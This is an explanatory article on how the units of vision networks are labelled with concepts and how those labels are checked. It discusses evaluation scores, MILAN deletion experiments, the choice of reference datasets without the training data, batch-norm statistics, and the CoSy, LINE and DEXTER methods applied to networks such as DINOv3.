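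| Label | Active images that show the concept ("recall") | Images of the concept that activate the unit ("precision") | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, recall can't distinguish the label "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog". (This recall is different from the automatic recall that Yang and colleagues report.) Human raters measure recall when they check a label only against a unit's top-activating images, as they did for labels from LaViSE, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. An explainer that tends to output general words such as "indoors" can get good ratings for many units in any network, because raters don't check the indoor pictures that don't activate the unit.

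Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for the scores themselves. Each test starts with a unit and its correct concept.

1. In the missing labels test, they remove a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow.
2. In the extra labels test, they add the label to random images until about twice as many have it, which makes the concept too broad.

The score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues applied the tests to 18 scores, using real units from vision and language models as well as simulated ones. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every case. The table shows some of the results for real units.

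| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Correlation, with half the images chosen for high activation | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fail |

Only three other scores clearly passed: cosine similarity, the F1-score (which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve. The rest failed mainly because many of them handle rare concepts badly. For example, if a unit is active only for the 10 accordion images among 10,000, adding the label "accordion" to 10 other images lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, but it lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5.

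Network Dissection therefore uses a sound score, whatever its other weaknesses. MILAN and CLIP-Dissect choose their labels with different versions of a weighted score, which passed with some settings and failed with others. Hernandez and colleagues evaluated MILAN by how similar its descriptions were to human ones. Oikarinen and colleagues also criticise this method, because it assumes that each unit has a single correct description. The people who wrote the human descriptions saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so their wording may be too general as well.

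Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable. A score that fails one may still be useful. In a second experiment, they used units whose correct label is known, such as output units, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation did best with 0.88, while IoU got 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Precision nearly matched IoU although it had failed the missing labels test. Most of the wrong labels in this experiment were probably different concepts rather than narrower versions of the right one, so precision's main weakness would rarely have mattered.

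### DeViL's maps for words outside the network's training

Given any word, DeViL can map where in an image a network's features make that word likely. Dani and colleagues present this as a way to examine words absent from the network's training data, such as "animal" for an ImageNet classifier, which learned only narrower classes. It is hard to tell whether such a map reflects the network or DeViL's translator.

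The best evidence that the maps reflect the network comes from pictures with writing in them. In a picture containing the written word "pizza", the maps for two CLIP networks mark the word, but the map for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet does not. Each network had its own translator, but all the translators learned from the same captions and used the same language model, so the difference most likely comes from the networks' features. This fits earlier independent findings that CLIP networks respond to written words. However, Dani and colleagues show only a few examples and don't report a score.

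Some of the failures Dani and colleagues report clearly come from the translator. In one image, the map for "aircraft" marked the plane precisely, but the map for "airplane" did not. Both maps used the same features, so the network can't have caused the difference. In another case, a CLIP network recognised a dog as an American Staffordshire Terrier with 44% confidence when choosing among ImageNet's class names, but DeViL failed to identify the breed. They suspect that the captions used for training rarely contain such words. A blank map is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent something.

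An ambiguous map can also describe the network accurately. For one picture, DeViL marked the same animal for both "horse" and "cow", and the CLIP network's own confidence was split between the two, with 67% for "horse" and 33% for "cow".

The map for "animal" is the hardest to interpret. It marks both the cat and the dog in a picture, even for the ImageNet network. That network learned to tell cats and dogs from furniture, and the translator could have learned from captions that both are animals. So the map shows that animals are decodable, but the category may come from the translator. In a version of the random-groups test, someone could replace the words for cats, buses and lamps in the captions with one invented word and train a new translator. If its map for the invented word were as precise as the one for "animal", precision alone would not be evidence that the network has a general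 category of animals.

A more direct check for class names is to delete the marked pixels and see whether the classifier's confidence in the class falls. An ImageNet classifier has no output for "animal", but one could add up its confidence in all the animal classes. This isn't possible for a word with no related classes.

### Deleting units by their descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues went beyond decodability and response by measuring how deleting units, or setting their activations to zero, affected the network's accuracy. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, they used MILAN to describe the units of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They ranked the units in seven ways: by the number of nouns, verbs, prepositions or adjectives in the description, and by its length, its grammatical complexity and how different in meaning its words were. For each ranking, they deleted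 the highest-ranked units first, 2% at a time, and measured accuracy on ImageNet validation images after each step. For comparison, they also deleted units in five random orders.

Deleting units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions reduced accuracy faster than deleting random units. Accuracy fell more slowly when the descriptions combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes. MILAN's words therefore carry some information about how important a unit is.

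That information may be little more than which layer the unit is in. Units whose descriptions had many adjectives were most common in early layers, and all later layers depend on the output of those layers. Each step deleted about 20 of the roughly 1,000 units involved. The first layer has only 64 units, so losing 20 of them would remove almost a third of its output. Comparing each group with random units from the same layers would show whether the descriptions add any information beyond the layer.

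Hernandez and colleagues also tested one description by changing images. MILAN had described a unit with words for both animals and vehicles, and the unit strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated picture, the network predicted "amphibian". In ImageNet, that class is for amphibious vehicles, and frogs and salamanders have their own classes. The prediction was therefore reasonable, and it is poor evidence of the confusion between vehicles and animals that they inferred from it.

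### Removing units that respond to text

The second deletion experiment is more convincing because Hernandez and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew what the network should not rely on. They took ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the images. A ResNet-18 trained on these images could partly rely on the written names. The test set had 100 images per class, each with a random and usually wrong name in the corner. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without misleading text.

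1. They ran MILAN on 1,024 units and selected the 300 whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter".
2. They deleted each of the 300 on its own and measured how much accuracy fell on validation images, which resembled the training images.
3. They then deleted the units cumulatively, starting with those whose loss did the least harm in step 2.

Deleting 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, which closed 44% of the gap to 69.9%. When Hernandez and colleagues applied steps 2 and 3 to all the units, without using the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than 1 point. The descriptions therefore helped find units that made the network rely on text, which is evidence that the words describe the network.

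The size of the improvement is less certain. The choice of 13 deletions came from measuring accuracy on the misleading images themselves, which someone repairing a network would not have. Choosing the number from validation images instead led to 8 deletions and a gain of 3.1 points, or about 31 of the 1,000 test images, in a single trained network. MILAN's descriptions suggest that the other 287 units also respond to text, but the experiment doesn't show that each of them contributed to the wrong answers.

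### What deletion can and cannot show

Deletion tests whether the network uses a unit, which is not the same as whether it uses the concept in the unit's label. In the two-unit example, deleting unit A reduces the bedroom score to unit B alone:

| Image | Score before deletion | Score after deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and lamp | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Bed, no lamp | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Lamp, no bed | 1 | 0 | −1 |
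| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Lamps made no difference to the score until the deletion upset the balance between the two units. But someone who had labelled unit A "lamp" would notice that scores fell most for bedrooms with lamps, and would wrongly conclude that the network used lamps to recognise bedrooms. Changing the concept in the image while leaving the network intact avoids this problem, and LINE includes such edits.

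The effect of a deletion also depends on the images used to measure it. In the text experiment, accuracy on validation images fell after the eighth deletion and did not recover, but accuracy on the misleading images kept rising until the thirteenth. This is probably because the text in the validation images was always correct, so units that respond to text were helpful there. Deleting the same units might have had almost no effect on images without text.

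Someone without the training data has the same coverage problem here as with labels. If a diagnostic network relies on markings that only one hospital uses, deleting the unit that detects them will barely change the network's output on X-rays from other hospitals, so the unit will seem unimportant.

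## Choosing and checking a reference dataset without the training data

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a reference dataset whose distribution is similar to that of the training data. They admit that this is "easier said than done", because very few large datasets have concept labels, so researchers mostly use Broden or CUB's bird photographs. Even if many more annotated datasets were available, someone without the training data could not compare any of them with the images the network learned from.

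Without the training data, researchers can still look for traces of it in the network, compare the labels that different image sets produce, and test labels on newly generated images.

### Traces of the training data in the network

A classifier's class names give a rough idea of what a reference dataset should contain. One can also run the classifier on a candidate dataset and count the images it confidently assigns to each class. If it assigns almost none to "hockey arena", the dataset probably can't show how the classifier recognises hockey arenas. This seems to have been the problem with Pascal. The count can mislead when the classifier is confident about images unlike any it learned from. Documentation also helps when it names a source of the training data. DINOv3's documentation mentions ImageNet, so ImageNet covers at least part of what that network learned from.

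Many convolutional networks contain a more detailed trace of their training data in their batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer normalises each channel (one filter's output) by subtracting its mean over the current batch of images and dividing by its standard deviation. After training, the network may have to process a single image, which gives no reliable mean, so the layer stores running averages of the means and variances from training. Anyone who downloads the weights also gets these averages. ResNet-18 stores a mean and a variance for each of 4,800 channels.

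These numbers allow a direct comparison with a reference dataset. Suppose that a channel has a stored mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and that its mean over the reference images is 0.05. The gap is

$$\frac{0.05 - 0.30}{0.20} = -1.25$$

so the channel is on average 1.25 standard deviations lower than it was in training. With 10,000 reference images, chance would typically shift the mean by about 0.01 standard deviations at most. The reference images must therefore lack something that raised this channel in training, or contain something that lowers it.

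Even the training images would show small gaps, because networks usually train on randomly cropped images and the running averages give more weight to recent batches, so the gaps are most useful for comparing candidate datasets. In this invented example with three channels, dataset B is the better choice.

| Channel | Stored mean | Stored standard deviation | Mean on A | Gap for A | Mean on B | Gap for B |
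|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.25 | 0.26 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −2.00 | 0.54 | −0.20 |

The evidence that these statistics carry useful information comes from a different application. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used them to synthesise images from a trained network without any data. Their method, DeepInversion, starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the network assigns the images to chosen classes. It also penalises noisy-looking images and adds a term that compares a batch of images $\hat x$ with the stored statistics of every layer $l$:

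$$R_{\mathrm{feature}}(\hat x) = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat x) - \mu_l^{\mathrm{stored}} \rVert + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat x) - \sigma_l^{2,\,\mathrm{stored}} \rVert$$

DeepDream, an older method without the added term, produced images that the inverted ResNet-50 always classified correctly. Other ImageNet networks did much worse on them, with a ResNet-18 classifying 28.0% correctly and a VGG-11 6.7%. With DeepInversion, these figures rose to 94.4% and 80.1%. Matching the statistics evidently made the images resemble ImageNet photographs in ways that helped other networks classify them.

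Yin and colleagues used the statistics only to make new images, so the idea of using them to choose among existing photographs is an inference from this result. They did compare photographs from other datasets with synthesised images in a related task. They removed half the filters of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and retrained the rest of the network to imitate the original's outputs on various sets of images.

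| Images used for retraining | Number of images | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 100,000 | 69.8% |
| MS COCO | 127,000 | 66.0% |
| Images from BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet | 100,000 | 63.0% |
| DeepInversion, with extra images chosen for diversity | 215,000 | 60.7% |
| DeepInversion | 165,000 | 55.9% |
| Pascal VOC | 9,900 | 54.4% |

Imitating a network requires images that bring out its behaviour, which is close to the coverage condition. COCO came within four points of ImageNet and did better than any of the generated images. Pascal did worst, but it had less than a tenth as many images as the others. A large collection of real photographs from a similar domain therefore seems preferable to images synthesised from the network, when one exists. The synthesised images also tend to have plain green or blue backgrounds, so an explainer that used them might miss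 units that respond to surroundings.

The stored statistics are least useful for detecting that a reference dataset lacks a rare concept. Suppose that accordions raise a channel by 2.0, that they affect 0.1% of all positions in the training images, and that the channel otherwise has a standard deviation of 0.20. A reference dataset with no accordions would lower the channel's mean by 0.002, or about 0.01 standard deviations, and its variance by 9%. Ordinary differences between datasets would hide both changes. But Network Dissection would label the channel by its strongest 0.5% of responses, so the missing accordions could change the label. The statistics also describe each channel separately, so they don't show which channels were active together.

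Networks without batch normalisation lack this trace. Vision transformers, including the DINOv3 networks and the leading pathology networks, generally use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics for each image separately and stores no averages. These networks do usually come with a mean and a standard deviation for each colour channel, which users need to prepare their images. Yin and colleagues note that commonly released networks use ImageNet's values. Other values might point to a different source, but ImageNet's values are weak evidence about the training data because people often copy them.

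### Agreement between two reference datasets

A simple check for any network is to label each unit with two reference datasets and compare the labels. When Ramaswamy and colleagues did this with ADE20k and Pascal, about half of 123 units received very different labels. With only one of the datasets, they would have had no reason to doubt those labels.

Agreement between datasets makes a label more credible only to the extent that the datasets have different weaknesses. Suppose each dataset gives the right label for 60% of units. If their errors are independent, and two wrong labels match 10% of the time, both datasets are right for 36% of units and both give the same wrong label for 1.6%. A label they agree on is then right 96% of the time. If the datasets instead share a gap, they might fail on the same 40% of units and give the same wrong label for four fifths of these. They would then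 agree on 92% of units rather than 37.6%, but the agreed labels would be right only 65% of the time.

When checking whether two reference datasets produce the same explanation, it is better to pair Broden with images from a different source than to split it into ADE20k and Pascal. Both of those consist of ordinary photographs, so they could easily share a gap. For the unit that responds to fluid in chest X-rays, both might produce "horizon". Similarly, two sets of X-rays whose annotators marked only organs would both produce "lung". An explainer that ignores the network's features and repeats common words would also give matching explanations on similar datasets.

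Disagreement doesn't show which label is wrong. Some of it may come only from different names for the same concept, such as "bus" and "autobus", or from a concept that one dataset lacks. Before counting disagreements, one should therefore merge synonyms and check that both datasets contain both concepts.

### Comparing the reference dataset with deployment images

Someone about to use a network often has unlabelled images of the kind it will process. Comparing these with the reference dataset shows whether the labels are likely to hold in use. It also gives indirect evidence about the training data if the unlabelled images and the training data come from the same source, such as the same hospital and scanners.

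An ordinary statistical test can show that two sets of images differ, but not how. *Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method that identifies which concepts have changed.

1. Train a network to predict concepts from annotated images.
2. Run it on both sets of images.
3. For each concept, test whether the predictions have a different distribution in the two sets.
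4. Rank the concepts by their share of the total test statistic, $t_i / \sum_l t_l$.

Wijaya and colleagues used a classifier's training data as the annotated set. Someone without the training data could use the reference dataset instead, since it already has concept labels, and compare it with the deployment images. That comparison would not include the training data.

The ranking can exaggerate a small difference. If the test statistics for "pacemaker", "rib" and "lung" are 0.40, 0.08 and 0.02, the shares are 80%, 16% and 4%. Statistics of 0.040, 0.008 and 0.002 would give the same shares, although the two datasets being compared would be nearly identical. With enough images, even differences this small become statistically significant, so one should check each statistic's size as well as its share.

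Wijaya and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets. One shows white squares, ellipses and hearts on a black background, and the classifier had to name the shape. When the researchers changed the sizes or positions of the shapes, their method detected the change, but methods that compared the classifier's outputs mostly missed it. A network trained to name shapes does not have to preserve size and position in its output. Anyone comparing a reference dataset with deployment images should compare activations inside the network as well as predictions, because very different images can produce similar predictions.

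A handful of annotated properties describe everything that varies in these artificial images, but annotators label only some of what varies in real photographs. If one hospital prints its logo on every X-ray and no one has labelled logos, this method would have no concept to report. Comparing each unit's activations on the two sets could reveal the difference, because a unit that responds to the logo would be much more active on one set, but a person would still have to find the cause.

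### Generated images as a test of a label

An image generator can supply pictures that no annotated dataset contains. CoSy (Concept Synthesis) uses such pictures to test whether a label fits a unit in the target network. It prompts a text-to-image generator with the label, runs the network on the generated pictures, and compares the unit's responses with its responses to a control set of natural images. If the label is right, the generated pictures should activate the unit more strongly than the control images do.

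*CoSy* measures the difference in two ways. The AUC is the share of pairs of a control and a generated image in which the generated image activates the unit more. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the difference between the average activations of the two sets, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. For example, if five control images give activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and three generated images give 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the generated image has the higher activation in 13 of the 15 pairs, so the AUC is 0.87. The average is 0.4 for the control images and 0.9 for the generated ones, and the standard deviation of the control activations is 0.37, so the MAD is about 1.4.

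For the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the true class names had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.47 for randomly chosen names. The units also responded slightly more strongly to generated images than to natural images of the same class. The test therefore works for ImageNet classes, which a generator trained on web images can reproduce well.

CoSy's control images should represent the concepts the network was trained on, so the test needs a substitute for the training data too. Suppose the X-ray unit has an activation of 5.0 for fluid around the lungs, 0.6 for horizons and 0.1 for other photographs. With everyday photographs as controls, the label "horizon" has an AUC of nearly 1, because every generated horizon activates the unit more than almost every control image does. If 20% of the controls were X-rays with fluid, the AUC would drop to 0.8. The image generator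 can't supply the missing X-rays, because it only generates images of the label's concept.

Like precision, the test can't detect a label that is too narrow, so "cocker spaniel" would score as well as "dog" for a unit that responds to all dogs.

### LINE

LINE, a method that Zaigrajew and colleagues applied to DINOv3, uses generated images to find a label for a unit, not just to test one. It requires access to the unit's activations but not to the network's weights.

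1. Run the network on 50 images of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and average the unit's activation for each class. Put the five highest-scoring class names and five random ones on a scoreboard, and score them again on generated images.
2. Show the scoreboard to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and ask it for a new concept related to those with the highest scores.
3. Have an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, draw five pictures of that concept from varied angles and in varied lighting.
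4. Run the target network on the pictures. The unit's average activation is the concept's score.
5. Add the concept to the scoreboard and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the language model has made ten proposals.
6. Ask the language model to sum up the three best concepts in one phrase, and score that phrase too. The highest-scoring concept on the scoreboard becomes the label.

For one unit of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The language model followed up on "pool table" with "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. Its third proposal, "weightlifting", scored 1.46 and became the label. No later proposal came close, and three of the ten proposals only repeated concepts from the starting list. After "weightlifting", the model proposed only concepts related to weights and bars, and did not test other features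 that the unit might respond to. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for units that respond to several things, and recommend that auditors report the whole scoreboard rather than only the top label.

Across the six networks in the main comparison, an average of 25% of the final labels were absent from the starting vocabulary, but a new phrase isn't always a better description. One DINOv3 unit received the label "longhorned vehicle", while CLIP-Dissect labeled it "elk" and INVERT labeled it "antelope". (INVERT chooses the annotated concept whose images the unit best separates from all others.) CoSy gave "longhorned vehicle" an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 and 0.78 for the two animal names. The generator's pictures for that phrase must have activated the unit, but a reader could hardly guess from the phrase what those pictures had in common.

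The search took about nine minutes per DINOv3 unit, most of it spent drawing pictures. At that rate, labelling all 768 units of the layer would take nearly five days on the same hardware.

### How much the DINOv3 scores show

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the methods on 100 DINOv3 units. The last column gives the average correlation between a unit's activations on natural rather than generated images and SigLIP's ratings of how well the label fits each image. SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP.

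| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.94 | 2.05 | 0.032 |
| LINE with FLUX, a different image generator | 0.91 | 1.86 | 0.029 |
| LINE's starting vocabulary only | 0.88 | 1.69 | 0.035 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.76 | 1.12 | 0.009 |
| INVERT | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.024 |

LINE has a large lead in AUC, but it searches for almost the same thing that CoSy measures. LINE looks for the phrase whose generated pictures activate the unit most, and CoSy checks whether generated pictures of the phrase activate the unit more than other images do. Both also use Stable Diffusion XL, but switching LINE to FLUX lowers its AUC by only 0.03, so the shared generator explains little of the lead. Changing the generator does not remove the overlap between what LINE searches for and what CoSy measures.

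The version of LINE with only the starting vocabulary suggests how much the shared goal matters. It doesn't use the language model and takes the best class name on the first scoreboard. Its AUC is 0.88, compared with 0.76 for INVERT, which also chose from ImageNet class names, according to Zaigrajew and colleagues. LINE therefore had two thirds of its lead over INVERT before the language model proposed anything, and that part of the lead may come mostly from choosing labels by their generated pictures. It may also arise because INVERT often used broader categories than the class names, such as "leporid" for rabbits and hares, and CoSy doesn't penalise narrow labels. CLIP-Dissect was at a disadvantage for a different reason, because Zaigrajew and colleagues removed the ImageNet class names that CoSy's developers had added to its word list, while LINE started from those names.

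The correlations avoid the overlap but are far less impressive. LINE still scores higher than both competing methods, but all the values are close to zero, and LINE's proposals did not improve on the starting vocabulary. For both networks trained on Places365, Describe-and-Dissect had a higher correlation than LINE. Joining LINE's three best concepts into one description raised the correlation for DINOv3 from 0.032 to 0.047 but slightly lowered the AUC. Many units probably respond to more than one concept, and a search for the single concept that excites a unit most leaves out the others.

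### What LINE borrows from other data

LINE doesn't need the target network's training images, but its scoreboard starts from ImageNet's class names and photographs. This choice favours DINOv3, which was trained partly on ImageNet, so the good result there is weak evidence that LINE would work on networks whose training data is entirely unknown.

When Zaigrajew and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the class names from the starting vocabulary, the AUC for DINOv3 fell only from 0.93 to 0.87. But the remaining 100 names were still a random sample of ImageNet, including animals, vehicles and household objects. Starting an X-ray network's scoreboard from these names would be a much harder test. In another experiment, LINE failed to find the feature behind a unit that it labelled "graduation attire", which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to starting labels unrelated to the feature.

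LINE also depends on what its image generator can draw. The generated images serve as the reference dataset, so they need to cover the relevant concepts, as any reference dataset does. Suppose the language model correctly proposes "fluid around the lungs" for the X-ray unit, but the generator draws a glossy anatomical diagram. The unit doesn't respond, so the correct label gets a low score and the search moves away from it. A better language model wouldn't solve this, because a proposal helps only if the generator can draw it. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect such problems in medicine and satellite imaging, and they warn that the starting labels could leave specialised subjects and demographic minorities under-represented.

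### Removing the concept from real images

Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked some labels by editing photographs. They used an image-editing model to remove the object named in a unit's label from pictures that strongly activated the unit, then measured the unit's activation again. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding units' activations nearly to zero. This is better evidence than a high score on generated pictures, because the edit should leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

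The test used a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, not DINOv3, and the photographs also came from Places365, so it doesn't show how well edits of borrowed images would work. Zaigrajew and colleagues show selected units but give no overall success rate, and they report that the editor sometimes left the object in place or altered something else. It also sometimes changed the image's resolution, which alone could lower a unit's activation. Removing a different object of similar size would be a useful control. If the activation fell just as much, the editing itself would be the more likely cause.

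### Searching for prompts by gradient

DEXTER, published by Carnemolla and colleagues in 2025, also searches for text whose generated images activate a unit. According to Zaigrajew and colleagues, it improves the prompt using gradients, which measure how a small change to the prompt would change the unit's activation. Computing them through the whole chain from prompt to image to activation uses a lot of memory and often limits such methods to older image generators. Anyone with the target network's weights can compute these gradients, even without the training data.

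Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the labels from both methods for units that an ImageNet network relies on to recognise particular classes. These are five of the units:

| Class the unit contributes to | DEXTER's label | LINE's label |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep | Tractor | Tractor |
| Jeep | Truck | European fire salamander |
| Daisy | Flower | Sulphur-crested cockatoo |
| Rifle | Pistol | Revolver |
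| Rifle | Rifle | Grand piano |

They are too generous in calling the two sets of labels strongly aligned for the jeep, daisy and rifle classes, since at least six of the 15 pairs name quite different things. LINE's pictures activated the units more than DEXTER's on average, so LINE's odd labels don't necessarily come from failed searches. The unit labelled both "flower" and "cockatoo" may respond to white and yellow, the colours of a daisy and a sulphur-crested cockatoo. If so, both labels are too specific, and a person would see this more easily from the generated pictures than from either word.
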